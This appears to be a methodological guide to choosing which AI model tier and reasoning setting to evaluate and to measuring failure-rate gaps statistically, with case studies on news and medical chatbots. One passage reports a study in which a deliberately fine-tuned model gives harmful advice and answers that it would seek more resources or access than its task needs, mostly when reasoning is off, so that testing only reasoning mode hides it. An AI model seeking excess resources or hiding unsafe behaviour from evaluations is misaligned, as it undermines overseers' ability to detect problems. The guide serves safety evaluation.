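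The November update also changed how the model on paid accounts responds to teenagers in difficult conversations about topics such as eating disorders and emotional dependence. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 followed the company's safety rules in 91% to 94% of these conversations, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-6, according to РБК-Україна. Teenagers on the free plan did not get GPT-6.2, so its results don't apply to them. The GPT-6 results may not either, because the free plan uses Luna.

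OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) doesn't show how many high-stakes conversations each model handles. It covers messages on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, excluding Codex and business accounts, and breaks them down by age, inferred gender, country and type of work, but not by model, plan or reasoning setting. For example, it lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing uses at work, but doesn't show whether those messages went to a fast default model or to one that reasoned first.

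## How to choose the tier to test

An evaluator can rarely test every model and setting that people use. Some researchers test the version most people get, and others test the strongest model for sale.

### The argument for testing what most people get

1. A model helps or harms people only when someone uses it.
2. Most people use the default, the configuration they get without choosing anything.
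3. So the default causes most of the benefit and harm, and researchers should test it.

The harm a model does isn't always proportional to how much it is used. One attacker using a model can harm thousands of people who have never opened a chatbot, and a developer's app can pass a model's mistakes on to all its customers.

The claim that most people use the default model fits what OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT, but OpenAI changed the free default three times in 2026. A study that takes a year to publish may describe a model that is no longer the default.

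Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if failure rates don't differ too much between tiers. Suppose 9,300 of 10,000 messages go to a default that fails 1% of the time, and the other 700 go to a reasoning setting that fails 30% of the time. The default produces 93 failures and the reasoning setting produces 210, so most of the harm comes from the setting that handles 7% of the messages.

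### The argument for testing the strongest model

1. Defaults soon catch up with today's strongest model.
2. The most serious harm may come from a few users, who will seek out the strongest model.
3. So a test of the default misses both next year's ordinary use and the worst harm, and researchers should test the strongest model.

Default models usually improve because the company releases a new small model with its own training and safeguards. That model may match the old flagship's benchmark scores but refuse different requests. Access can also get worse, as it did when free ChatGPT users lost the router.

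A few users may well cause or suffer the worst harm, but they won't all use the strongest model. Someone planning a cyberattack might prefer a weaker open model that nobody monitors. A teenager in a mental health crisis is probably using whatever model the free app provides.

### Matching the tier to the question

Both arguments are sound for some questions. The evaluator therefore has to settle the question before choosing a model.

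| Question | What to test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average effect on the public? | The default, plus any other configuration with enough use or a high enough failure rate to matter | A failure rate weighted by use |
| What is the worst credible harm? | The most capable configuration an attacker could get, and capable ones with weaker safeguards | The most serious harm that testers achieve with real effort |
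| What is the highest ability? | The strongest model with good tools, at several effort settings | The best result |
| How does it affect a vulnerable group? | The configuration that group gets, including any age or safety settings | The failure rate within the group |
| Should an organisation deploy it next year? | The product it would buy today, then the version it will actually launch | Whether each version meets a standard fixed in advance |

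Evaluators need to test a model at several effort settings to find its highest ability, because the setting with the most reasoning doesn't always perform best. It didn't for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google's cyber tests.

A vulnerable group needs its own result because an average can hide what happens to it. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. If the failure rate on those messages rose from 2% to 12%, the rate for all messages would rise by only 0.19 percentage points. But people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is about 50 million. The study also left out users who gave their age as under 18, so it can't show how much teenagers use ChatGPT to discuss these topics.

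For a decision about next year, testing today's strongest model gives an early indication of what a cheaper model may soon be able to do. It is a poor guide to the cheaper model's safety, which can improve or worsen between releases, as it did with Google's Flash models. A hospital planning to launch a symptom checker could set its test questions and pass mark now, test the current product, and repeat the test on the version it will launch.

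### The weighted estimate

For the average effect on the public, the overall failure rate R is the sum over configurations of each one's share of use multiplied by its failure rate:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of use that goes to configuration i, and the shares add up to 1. The rate rᵢ is how often that configuration fails on the prompts that reach it.

Suppose the default fails on 2% of its messages and the reasoning setting fails on 6%. If 7% of messages go to the reasoning setting, then

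R = 0.93 × 2% + 0.07 × 6% = 2.28%.

If half of messages go to the configuration with the 6% failure rate, the overall failure rate is R = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%. That is 40,000 failures in a million messages instead of 22,800, although neither configuration's failure rate has changed.

The shares have to be in the same unit as the rates. A failure rate per message needs shares of messages, so OpenAI's 7% figure for free users can't be used with it, because that figure counts people.

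### Why the same prompts for every tier can mislead

In the invented example, reasoning has three times the failure rate of the default, but it may still be the better setting. People who turn on reasoning often do so because their question is hard. Suppose these are the failure rates on easy and hard questions:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Mix of questions it receives | Overall failure rate |
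|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1% | 11% | 90% easy, 10% hard | 2% |
| Reasoning | 0.6% | 6.6% | 10% easy, 90% hard | 6% |

Reasoning prevents 40% of failures on both kinds of question. Its overall failure rate is higher than the default's only because it gets most of the hard questions. If the people who chose reasoning had asked the default the same questions, 10% of the answers would have failed instead of 6%.

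Suppose an evaluator gives both settings the same test, half easy and half hard. The default fails 6% of the time and reasoning fails 3.6%. The test correctly shows that reasoning is better, but weighting these rates by how often each setting is used gives 5.8%, more than twice the true rate of 2.28%, because the test has a much larger share of hard questions than the default normally gets.

Identical prompts are therefore right for finding out what would happen if people switched settings, and prompts typical of each setting are right for estimating how often answers fail today.

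The difference also matters for forecasts. The 4% figure assumed that reasoning would still fail 6% of the time when it handled half of all messages. That could happen if people started asking many more hard questions. But if a router moved some of the default's existing messages to reasoning, most of those would be easy, and the overall failure rate would fall to about 1.9%.

### A study of news answers

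The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the tier most people get. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to four chatbots between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with sources.

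The researchers used the free versions with default settings and gave two reasons. They wanted to reproduce the default experience, which they thought was probably the most common. They also believed everyone should have access to accurate news, whether or not they pay. The second reason would justify testing free versions even if most people paid.

| Chatbot | Answers with a significant problem | Default when tested | Default on 16 October 2025 |
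|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | GPT-4o | GPT-5 basic |
| Copilot | 37% | No choice of model | Quick Response |
| Gemini | 76% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Perplexity | 30% | No choice of model | Default search, no choice of model |

The 45% figure weights each chatbot about equally, so it does not estimate how often users see a bad answer. With hypothetical usage shares of 80% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini, and 5% for each of the other two, the weighted rate would be about 40%. Any set of shares would give a rate between 30% and 76%.

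The input also differed from ordinary use. The questions came from real search queries, but the broadcasters began each one by asking the chatbot to use their own sources where possible. Many broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally stop chatbots from accessing their articles. Both choices helped them study how chatbots handle their journalism, but few users add such a request to their questions, and it is unclear how the results would change without it.

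The EBU also considered testing Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, but left them out because they often did not appear for these questions. It cites surveys in which about 7% of people used AI assistants for news each week, while more than half had seen an AI-generated search response. For other kinds of question, the summaries may reach far more people than chatbots do.

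ChatGPT's default model had changed by the time the EBU published its results in October. The EBU acknowledges that updates may have improved the answers, but says that the free versions had changed less than the paid ones. The objection that the models were outdated is weakest for Gemini, which had the worst results and still used the same default model. The BBC's own share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. However, the EBU says that it used the free versions "this time", which suggests that some of the earlier versions were different, so the fall may reflect a change of tier as well as of date.

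The study is good evidence about the free chatbots of mid-2025, but it did not test any paid versions, so its conclusion that AI assistants are not a reliable way to get news goes beyond its evidence. The EBU (2025) says in its press release that it is looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would help keep the findings current as the defaults change.

### A study of medical advice

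In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) also chose their main model for its popularity. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

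The team picked GPT-4o as the model the public was most likely to use. It picked the other two for their features rather than their likely public use: Llama 3 because developers could build specialised medical models on its open weights, and Command R+ because it searches the internet before answering.

Participants who used a language model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly.

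The study took place between August and October 2024 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company had since phased out the tested model and, citing internal data, that current models were much better at health questions. In the same article, Ethan Goh, who leads an AI research network at Stanford University, pointed out that people may ask about invented symptoms differently from their own.

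Vinay Prasad made a broader version of the objection in his newsletter, about another medical study. The researchers had finished testing in February 2026 and published in June, and he called the paper already obsolete. But a four-month delay doesn't show that newer models would give a different result.

Bean and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply, but they had already raised the issue in their paper. They expected newer models and reasoning models to do better on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether real users would benefit.

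Their results show why better benchmark scores may not be enough. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full description, so better medical knowledge could add at most about 5 points. In conversations with participants, it mentioned one only 65.7% of the time, and participants often left that condition out of their final answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms.

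A newer model could reduce these failures by asking better questions. OpenAI told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. This makes improvement plausible, but it doesn't show that users now make better decisions.

Tests without human users give mixed evidence. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) reports scores on long medical conversations of 31.5% for GPT-4o and 59.75% for GPT-5 at high effort, and a second scoring method gave a similar gap. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports almost no difference between the two models. GPT-4o was right in 42.0% of 112 responses and GPT-5 in 45.5%, well within the margin of error, although GPT-5 wrote about 20 times as many tokens. Neither result can replace a new study with people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants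 with simulated ones, the results did not predict how the real participants did.

GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for a study of the public in 2024, although participants used it on a research platform rather than in ChatGPT. The paper's results support its conclusion that none of the tested models was ready for direct patient care. On their website, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors", but a study from 2024 can't show that this is still true. OpenAI's claim that the problem has since become much smaller also needs independent evidence.

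### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the claim, including whom it is about, what counts as a failure and what period it covers.
2. List the configurations those people can reach. Check the defaults in the product itself on the day of the test, because help pages can be out of date.
3. Use the question to choose among them. If the budget covers only one configuration, limit the conclusion to that one.
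4. Collect prompts typical of each configuration. If the question is whether people should switch, give every configuration the same prompts as well.
5. Report each configuration's result separately, with its version, reasoning setting and test date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised medical trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version.
6. If the shares of use are known, calculate the weighted rate. If they are secret, give a range over plausible shares.
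7. Decide what would trigger a new test, such as a change of default.

Companies rarely publish the shares needed for step 6. OpenAI could calculate some of them, since the data Chatterji and colleagues used include each user's subscription plan and message count for each day.

Without those figures, an evaluator can still work out how much the shares matter. With failure rates of 2% for the default and 6% for reasoning, the overall rate is 2 + 4w percent, where w is the fraction of messages that go to reasoning. If w could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the overall rate is between 2.04% and 4%. The evaluator can then claim that fewer than 5% of answers fail, but should add a condition to any claim that fewer than 3% fail, because that is true only if w is below 25%. If nothing is known about the shares, the overall rate could be anywhere from the lowest rate to the highest, here 2%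 to 6%.

The prompts that reach each configuration may also be secret. In that case, the evaluator can report separate failure rates for easy and hard questions, and vary the mix of easy and hard questions as well as the shares. The range will be wider, but a reader who later learns the real figures can calculate the overall rate without repeating the test.

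## How to measure the gap

A research group that has already tested a stand-in can run it and the reasoning model on a sample of the same test items, then estimate the gap from the items where their results differ. The group doesn't have to repeat the whole study on the reasoning model.

Suppose a group gave a hybrid model 10,000 medical questions with reasoning off. The model failed 8% of them, and the group concluded that the model's failure rate was below 13%. The group now wants to know whether that conclusion holds with reasoning on.

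### Setting a margin and drawing a sample

The *equivalence margin* is the largest gap that would leave the conclusion unchanged. By the S + D criterion, the claim that the rate is below 13% holds if the rate increases by less than 5 points, so the margin is 5 points. If the group had claimed a rate below 11%, the margin would be 3 points.

The group should write down the margin before the test, because afterwards it could pick one that fits the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method that suits this kind of study, though Kaplan built it to detect changes in a model after fine-tuning. He uses 5 points as a reference but acknowledges that he did not choose that figure before measuring.

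The group then draws a random subset of its questions, say 1,000. Retesting only the questions that the model failed would make almost any model look better. If a model fails each question at random 8% of the time, it will fail only about 8% of those questions on a second run. Its failure rate appears to drop from 100% to 8%, although the model hasn't changed. When failures are rare, the group can include extra failed questions, but it also has to sample the others and weight the results so that each kind counts in proportion to its share of the full set.

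Many tests contain clusters of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends drawing whole clusters when estimating variance from a subset of the questions, so that the sample shows how strongly the answers within a cluster agree.

### Changing one thing at a time

The stand-in and the target often differ in several ways. A ladder of tests that changes one thing at each step shows where the gap comes from. The ladder below runs from GPT-6 Luna without reasoning to the GPT-6.2 Astra that the doctor in the opening case may be using. It assumes that OpenAI's interface accepts each setting.

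| Step | What changes | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (two runs) | GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off |
| 1 | Reasoning | GPT-6 Luna, medium effort |
| 2 | Effort | GPT-6 Luna, high effort |
| 3 | Tier | GPT-6 Astra, high effort |
| 4 | Generation | GPT-6.2 Astra, high effort |
| 5 | Tools | GPT-6.2 Astra, high effort, web search |
| 6 | Product instead of API | GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT's Work area, with the closest settings available |

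Kaplan calls step 0 a *null test*. Both runs use the same configuration, so any difference between them is noise. A difference in a later step has to be clearly larger to count as a real gap. Across 40 configurations, Kaplan found that two runs typically differed by about 3 points on his 180 questions about self-interest.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 keep the weights fixed. Moving from Luna to Astra in step 3 changes the size, the training data and probably the safety training, and outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes. OpenAI's interface doesn't accept a temperature setting when reasoning is on, so the group should leave the temperature unset in the non-reasoning runs too.

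The measured effect of a setting can depend on the order in which settings are added. Suppose a model fails 12% of questions with neither reasoning nor search, 6% with reasoning alone, 4% with search alone and 3% with both. Adding reasoning first lowers the failure rate by 6 points, but adding it after search lowers it by only 1. If the group suspects that two settings interact like this, it should test all four combinations.

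Kaplan's main result shows why the reasoning step matters. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small hybrid model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. In one version, three quarters of the answers were subtly harmful. He then asked that version unrelated questions, such as whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the aligned answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct answers, and the confidence interval included zero. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. On medical questions, the same model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

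Someone who tested only the reasoning mode would have approved a model that was unsafe once an operator turned reasoning off to save money. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, so a test that varies reasoning effort but starts at "low" could also miss it. Kaplan caused the damage deliberately in a small open model, so the result doesn't show how often such a large gap occurs in commercial products.

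### Noise from seeds and settings

A model that samples its answers can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by running nine small reasoning models on maths benchmarks 20 times each. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the sampler picks.

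The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on AIME 2024. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 3.3 points. The upper end of the range is probably a mistake. If the 30 results are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, and none of the AIME 2024 figures in the paper's main results table is above 8.9. Even so, two equally good models could easily score 10 points apart if each is run only once.

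Other choices moved the scores by similar amounts:

- Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 shifted accuracy by up to 15 points.
- Changing top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, shifted it by up to 8 points.
- Running the same model on different computer clusters shifted it by up to 8 points on AIME 2024.
- Switching the evaluation software left one model's score unchanged and moved another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

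Such noise can make a gap appear where none exists. The developers of OpenRS, a set of models given extra reinforcement learning, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests under standard conditions, they found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model. They recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten random seeds. Their evidence comes from models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and scores varied much less between runs on larger benchmarks such as MATH-500.

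Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always outputs the most probable next token, doesn't guarantee repeatable results. Latif and colleagues tested the same models twice this way, with the same recorded settings. A retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original's in one run and 5.5 points lower in the other. They based their main analysis on eight sampled responses per prompt instead. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the average less reliable.

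Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest finding the best temperature for each model and then keeping it fixed. That is sensible for comparing two models at their best. To find out what users get, the group should keep each product's default temperature, even if another setting would score higher.

### More samples or more questions

Repeated samples reduce only part of the error. Miller divides the variance of an estimated gap into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from each model's randomness:

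Var(D) = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n.

Here n is the number of questions and K the number of answers per question from each model. ω² measures how much the true gap varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of models A and B. Raising n shrinks every term, but raising K shrinks only the last two.

In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9 and each σ² is 1/6. With these values and 4,000 answers per model, asking 1,000 questions four times each gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and asking 4,000 questions once gives 1.1. New questions are therefore more useful than repeats if the group has them. If the benchmark is small and fixed, repeats can still help a lot. With 198 questions, going from one answer to ten per question lowers the smallest gap the test would reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

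Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, confirmed this on real results from many pairs of models. In question-by-question comparisons, the models' own randomness usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a model at 50% accuracy typically needs an 11-point lead for statistical significance if researchers compare only average scores. Matching results by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

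### Blinding the judge

A judge may score answers higher if they are labeled as coming from the reasoning model. The group should remove model names and settings, shuffle the answers from both modes together, and send the judge only the final answer. If users can see the trace, the judge should score it in a separate request, as in Latif and colleagues' tests, so that a harmful trace can't affect the score of a harmless answer.

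Blinding doesn't remove every bias, because reasoning can change the style of an answer. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If the true failure rate is r, the measured rate is 0.9r + 0.05(1 − r). When the judge's error rates are the same for both modes, a true gap of 3 points shrinks only slightly, to about 2.6. But suppose the reasoning mode writes longer answers, and the judge wrongly flags 8% of its good answers instead of 5%. If both modes really fail 8% of the time, the measured rates are 14.6% with reasoning and 11.8% without, a false gap of 2.8 points.

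The group can check for this by having people label a random sample of answers from each mode. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) shows how to include a judge's rates of correct and false alarms in the estimate and let those rates differ between parts of the test.

Published figures on how much the judge matters differ widely because they measure different things. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the noise. Kaplan used one judge throughout, so the judge's general strictness cancelled out when he compared two models. *CyclicJudge* (2026) measures how far a score depends on which judge a researcher chooses. It attributes more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores to differences between judges when each score comes from one judge. A group that measures a gap should therefore use the same judge and the same instructions for both modes,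 and should not compare its results with older ones from a different judge.

Even then, another judge might find a different gap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors in its safety and ideology tests were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error. The problem is probably smaller for a gap than for a single score, but rescoring a few hundred pairs with a second judge and reworded instructions would show how much it matters.

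### Missing answers

Reasoning models sometimes use up their token limit before they answer. Kaplan allowed 8,000 tokens per reply, asked again up to three times when no answer appeared, and reported these cases separately from the aligned rate. Latif and colleagues also calculated the gap using only the prompts that both modes answered.

Neither leaving out missing answers nor counting them as failures is right for every claim. Leaving them out is reasonable for a claim about the quality of completed answers, but the remaining questions may be easier than average. Counting them as failures better reflects the view of a patient who gets no answer.

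The group should choose its main rule for scoring cut-off answers in advance, then also report the gap under the alternative rules. If 25 of the answers it counted as passes were cut off with reasoning on, counting them as failures would raise the gap by 2.5 points. The group can also rerun those questions with a higher limit to find out whether the model or the limit was responsible.

### The paired difference and its error

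Suppose the group has run the 1,000 questions in both modes and every answer is complete:

| | Passes with reasoning | Fails with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without reasoning** | 860 | 60 |
| **Fails without reasoning** | 30 | 50 |

The failure rate is 8% without reasoning and 11% with it, a gap of 3 points. The 910 questions with the same result in both modes don't affect the gap. Of the other 90, the model fails 60 only with reasoning and 30 only without it, which gives (60 − 30) / 1,000 = 3%.

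To find the standard error, the group gives each question a difference of +1 if it fails only with reasoning, −1 if it fails only without, and 0 otherwise. The average of the squared differences is 90/1,000 = 0.09. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance, 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891. The standard error is therefore

SE = √(0.0891 / 1,000) ≈ 0.94 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 0.94, or about 1.15 to 4.85 points. It doesn't include zero, so the model very probably fails more often with reasoning on. An exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.002, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 if both directions were equally likely.

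If the group had saved only the two failure rates, and not the result for every question, it couldn't have matched the questions. The standard error would then be 1.31 points instead of 0.94. Miller calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it needs no extra answers.

Related questions widen the interval. Suppose the 1,000 questions are 250 cases, each worded four ways, and the model always gets the same result on all four. The test then contains only 250 independent results, and the standard error doubles to 1.9 points. On DROP, a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for these clusters tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that accounts for both pairing and clusters.

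### Testing whether the gap is small enough

A statistically significant gap can still be too small to change a conclusion. An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out gaps as large as the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against an increase and one against a decrease of 5 points or more, each at the usual 5% level. The result passes both tests exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

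Here the 90% interval is 3 ± 1.645 × 0.94, or about 1.45 to 4.55 points. It lies within the 5-point margin, so the claim of a failure rate below 13% holds with reasoning on. But it extends beyond a 3-point margin, so the claim of a rate below 11% doesn't carry over. The uncertainty in the original 8% makes almost no difference, because that figure comes from 10,000 questions.

Kaplan reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval, which here would be ±4.55 points. Readers can compare this number with the margin their decision requires.

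A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two modes are equivalent. If the group had tested only 100 questions and found 6 failures only with reasoning and 3 only without it, the gap would again be 3 points. But the 95% interval would run from −2.9 to 8.9 and the 90% interval from −1.9 to 7.9, so the test would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

The number of questions needed rises quickly as the margin gets smaller. This table assumes that the true gap is zero and that 9% of questions change result between modes, as in the example:

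| Margin | Questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 310 |
| 3 points | about 860 |
| 2 points | about 1,930 |
| 1 point | about 7,710 |

If the true gap is 3 points, a group needs about 1,380 questions to have the same 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5. The group in the example was slightly lucky, since its 1,000 questions gave it about a 68% chance.

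For planning, Kaplan uses the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On his battery of 35 harmful requests, that change was 11 to 23 points. Many refusal gaps between reasoning and non-reasoning modes, such as those in the Qwen3 models, are smaller, so a test of this size would usually miss them.

### Predicting the gap for an untested pair

Researchers sometimes can't test the target at all, for example because it isn't available yet. They can then use gaps from earlier pairs of models to predict the new one. The right tool is a *prediction interval*, which is wider than a confidence interval because it has to cover a single new pair and not just the average. If k pairs have a mean gap of D̄ and a standard deviation of s, the interval is

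D̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It assumes that the gaps roughly follow a bell curve and that the new pair is similar to the old ones.

For example, switching reasoning on raised the unsafe rates of the four Qwen3 models by 5.7, 9.1, 2.5 and 1.7 points, for a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of about 3.4. With four pairs, the critical t value is 3.18, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about −7 to 17 points. Although all four gaps were positive, the interval includes zero, so the data can't predict the sign of the next one.

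More pairs would narrow the range at first, because t falls as k grows. With the same mean and standard deviation, ten pairs would give a range of about −3 to 13, and twenty pairs about −2.5 to 12. Adding more pairs beyond that wouldn't narrow it much further, because the gaps differ from model to model. Testing each pair on more questions would narrow the range only to the extent that measurement noise causes those differences.

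The interval also understates the uncertainty for most uses. The four models come from one family, so they are weak evidence about the effects of another company's training. Gaps in percentage points depend on the starting rate, too. Claude Opus 4.1 had an unsafe rate of 1.55% without extended thinking, so reasoning could not have lowered it by 7 points. When researchers have only a few old pairs, they will usually learn more from even a small test of the new model than from the prediction.

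### Checking the product against the API

Step 6 of the ladder is the hardest to run, because a consumer product adds a hidden system prompt and may use a differently tuned model under the same name. If the product's terms allow it, the group can manually enter 100 randomly chosen questions from its set, each in a new conversation with memory and custom instructions turned off. It records the subscription plan, model label, effort setting and date, and runs the same questions through the API that day.

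If 9% of results change on a set of 100 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the check will reliably detect only differences of 8 points or more. It can reveal that the product searches the web or refuses a whole category of questions, but it can't confirm that the two score within a point or two of each other.

The model behind an API name can also change. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. He also cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. When they asked the same version twice, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

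To notice such changes, the group can keep a fixed set of questions private and rerun it every month. It needs to compare any shift in the results with the ordinary variation between two runs on the same day. A larger shift can still occur when the model hasn't changed. When Kaplan ran an unmodified open model on different rented servers, its results varied by up to about 3 points.

### Cost, retired models and repeat tests

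Reasoning uses most of the tokens. If an answer takes 500 tokens without reasoning and 10,000 with it, running steps 0 to 5 of the ladder on 1,000 questions would take about 51 million tokens. The two runs without reasoning would use only 1 million of those.

The group can save money by testing the two ends first, since the claim depends only on the total gap. That takes about 10.5 million tokens. If the total gap is within the margin, the group can stop. If it isn't, testing the four steps in between on 300 questions each adds 12 million tokens and will usually reveal any step that changes the failure rate by 5 points or more.

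Access to strong models can still be too expensive for a small university group. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that without specific funding, independent researchers may keep testing older models they can use for free. They propose that funders pay for API access but do not estimate how much this would narrow the gap between published studies and the frontier.

Providers also withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can rerun the stand-in. If the group saved every question and answer, it can still pair the old answers with new ones from the target and have one judge score both, but it can't repeat the null test or try the old model with a higher token limit. If it saved only the overall failure rate, it has to make the weaker unpaired comparison, and any difference may come from a change of judge. It is therefore best to run the ladder before the provider withdraws the stand-in.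 With open models, researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights.

The group should retest when the provider changes the default model or effort setting, when the monthly check shows a shift beyond ordinary noise, or when someone wants to use the result for a new model. It doesn't have to repeat the whole ladder each time. If only the default effort has changed, it can rerun just the effort step. It should retest sooner when the interval ends close to the margin, such as at 4.55 with a margin of 5, because a small change could reverse the conclusion.

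### Reporting what was tested

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that evaluate language models. Version 1.2 has 13 items in four blocks:

- **The model (items 1–3):** the exact version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of the test.
- **The tier (items 4–6):** the tier and the reason for choosing it, whether the claim is about the frontier, deployed products or one tier, and any comparison model or group.
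- **The configuration (items 7–11):** whether reasoning was on, the effort or token budget, the tools, the scaffolding, and the prompting strategy.
- **The evaluation (items 12–13):** the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the version, the scope of the claim or, where it applies, the reasoning setting. Reporting these would add about two sentences to a typical paper. The checklist's separate specification instead bases rejection on the version and the test date, and they say they have not yet reconciled the two rules. A paper that reports all four items can satisfy both rules.

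None of the 13 titles mentions the judge or missing answers. A study of the gap should report the judge, missing answers, the equivalence margin, and how many questions changed result in each direction.

The group in the example could state its conclusion like this, with the exact model identifier and date filled in:

> In [month and year], we tested [model version] through the API without tools. With reasoning off, it failed 8% of 10,000 medical questions. On a random 1,000 of these questions, its failure rate was 3 percentage points higher with reasoning on at medium effort (90% interval 1.45 to 4.55), which is within the 5-point margin we set in advance. We did not test other models, other effort settings or the consumer product.

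An abstract may have room for only one sentence, such as "[Model version] failed 8% of medical questions with reasoning off and about 11% with it on." That is shorter than most abstracts' conclusions about "AI", and a doctor can tell from it whether the study tested the model she uses.
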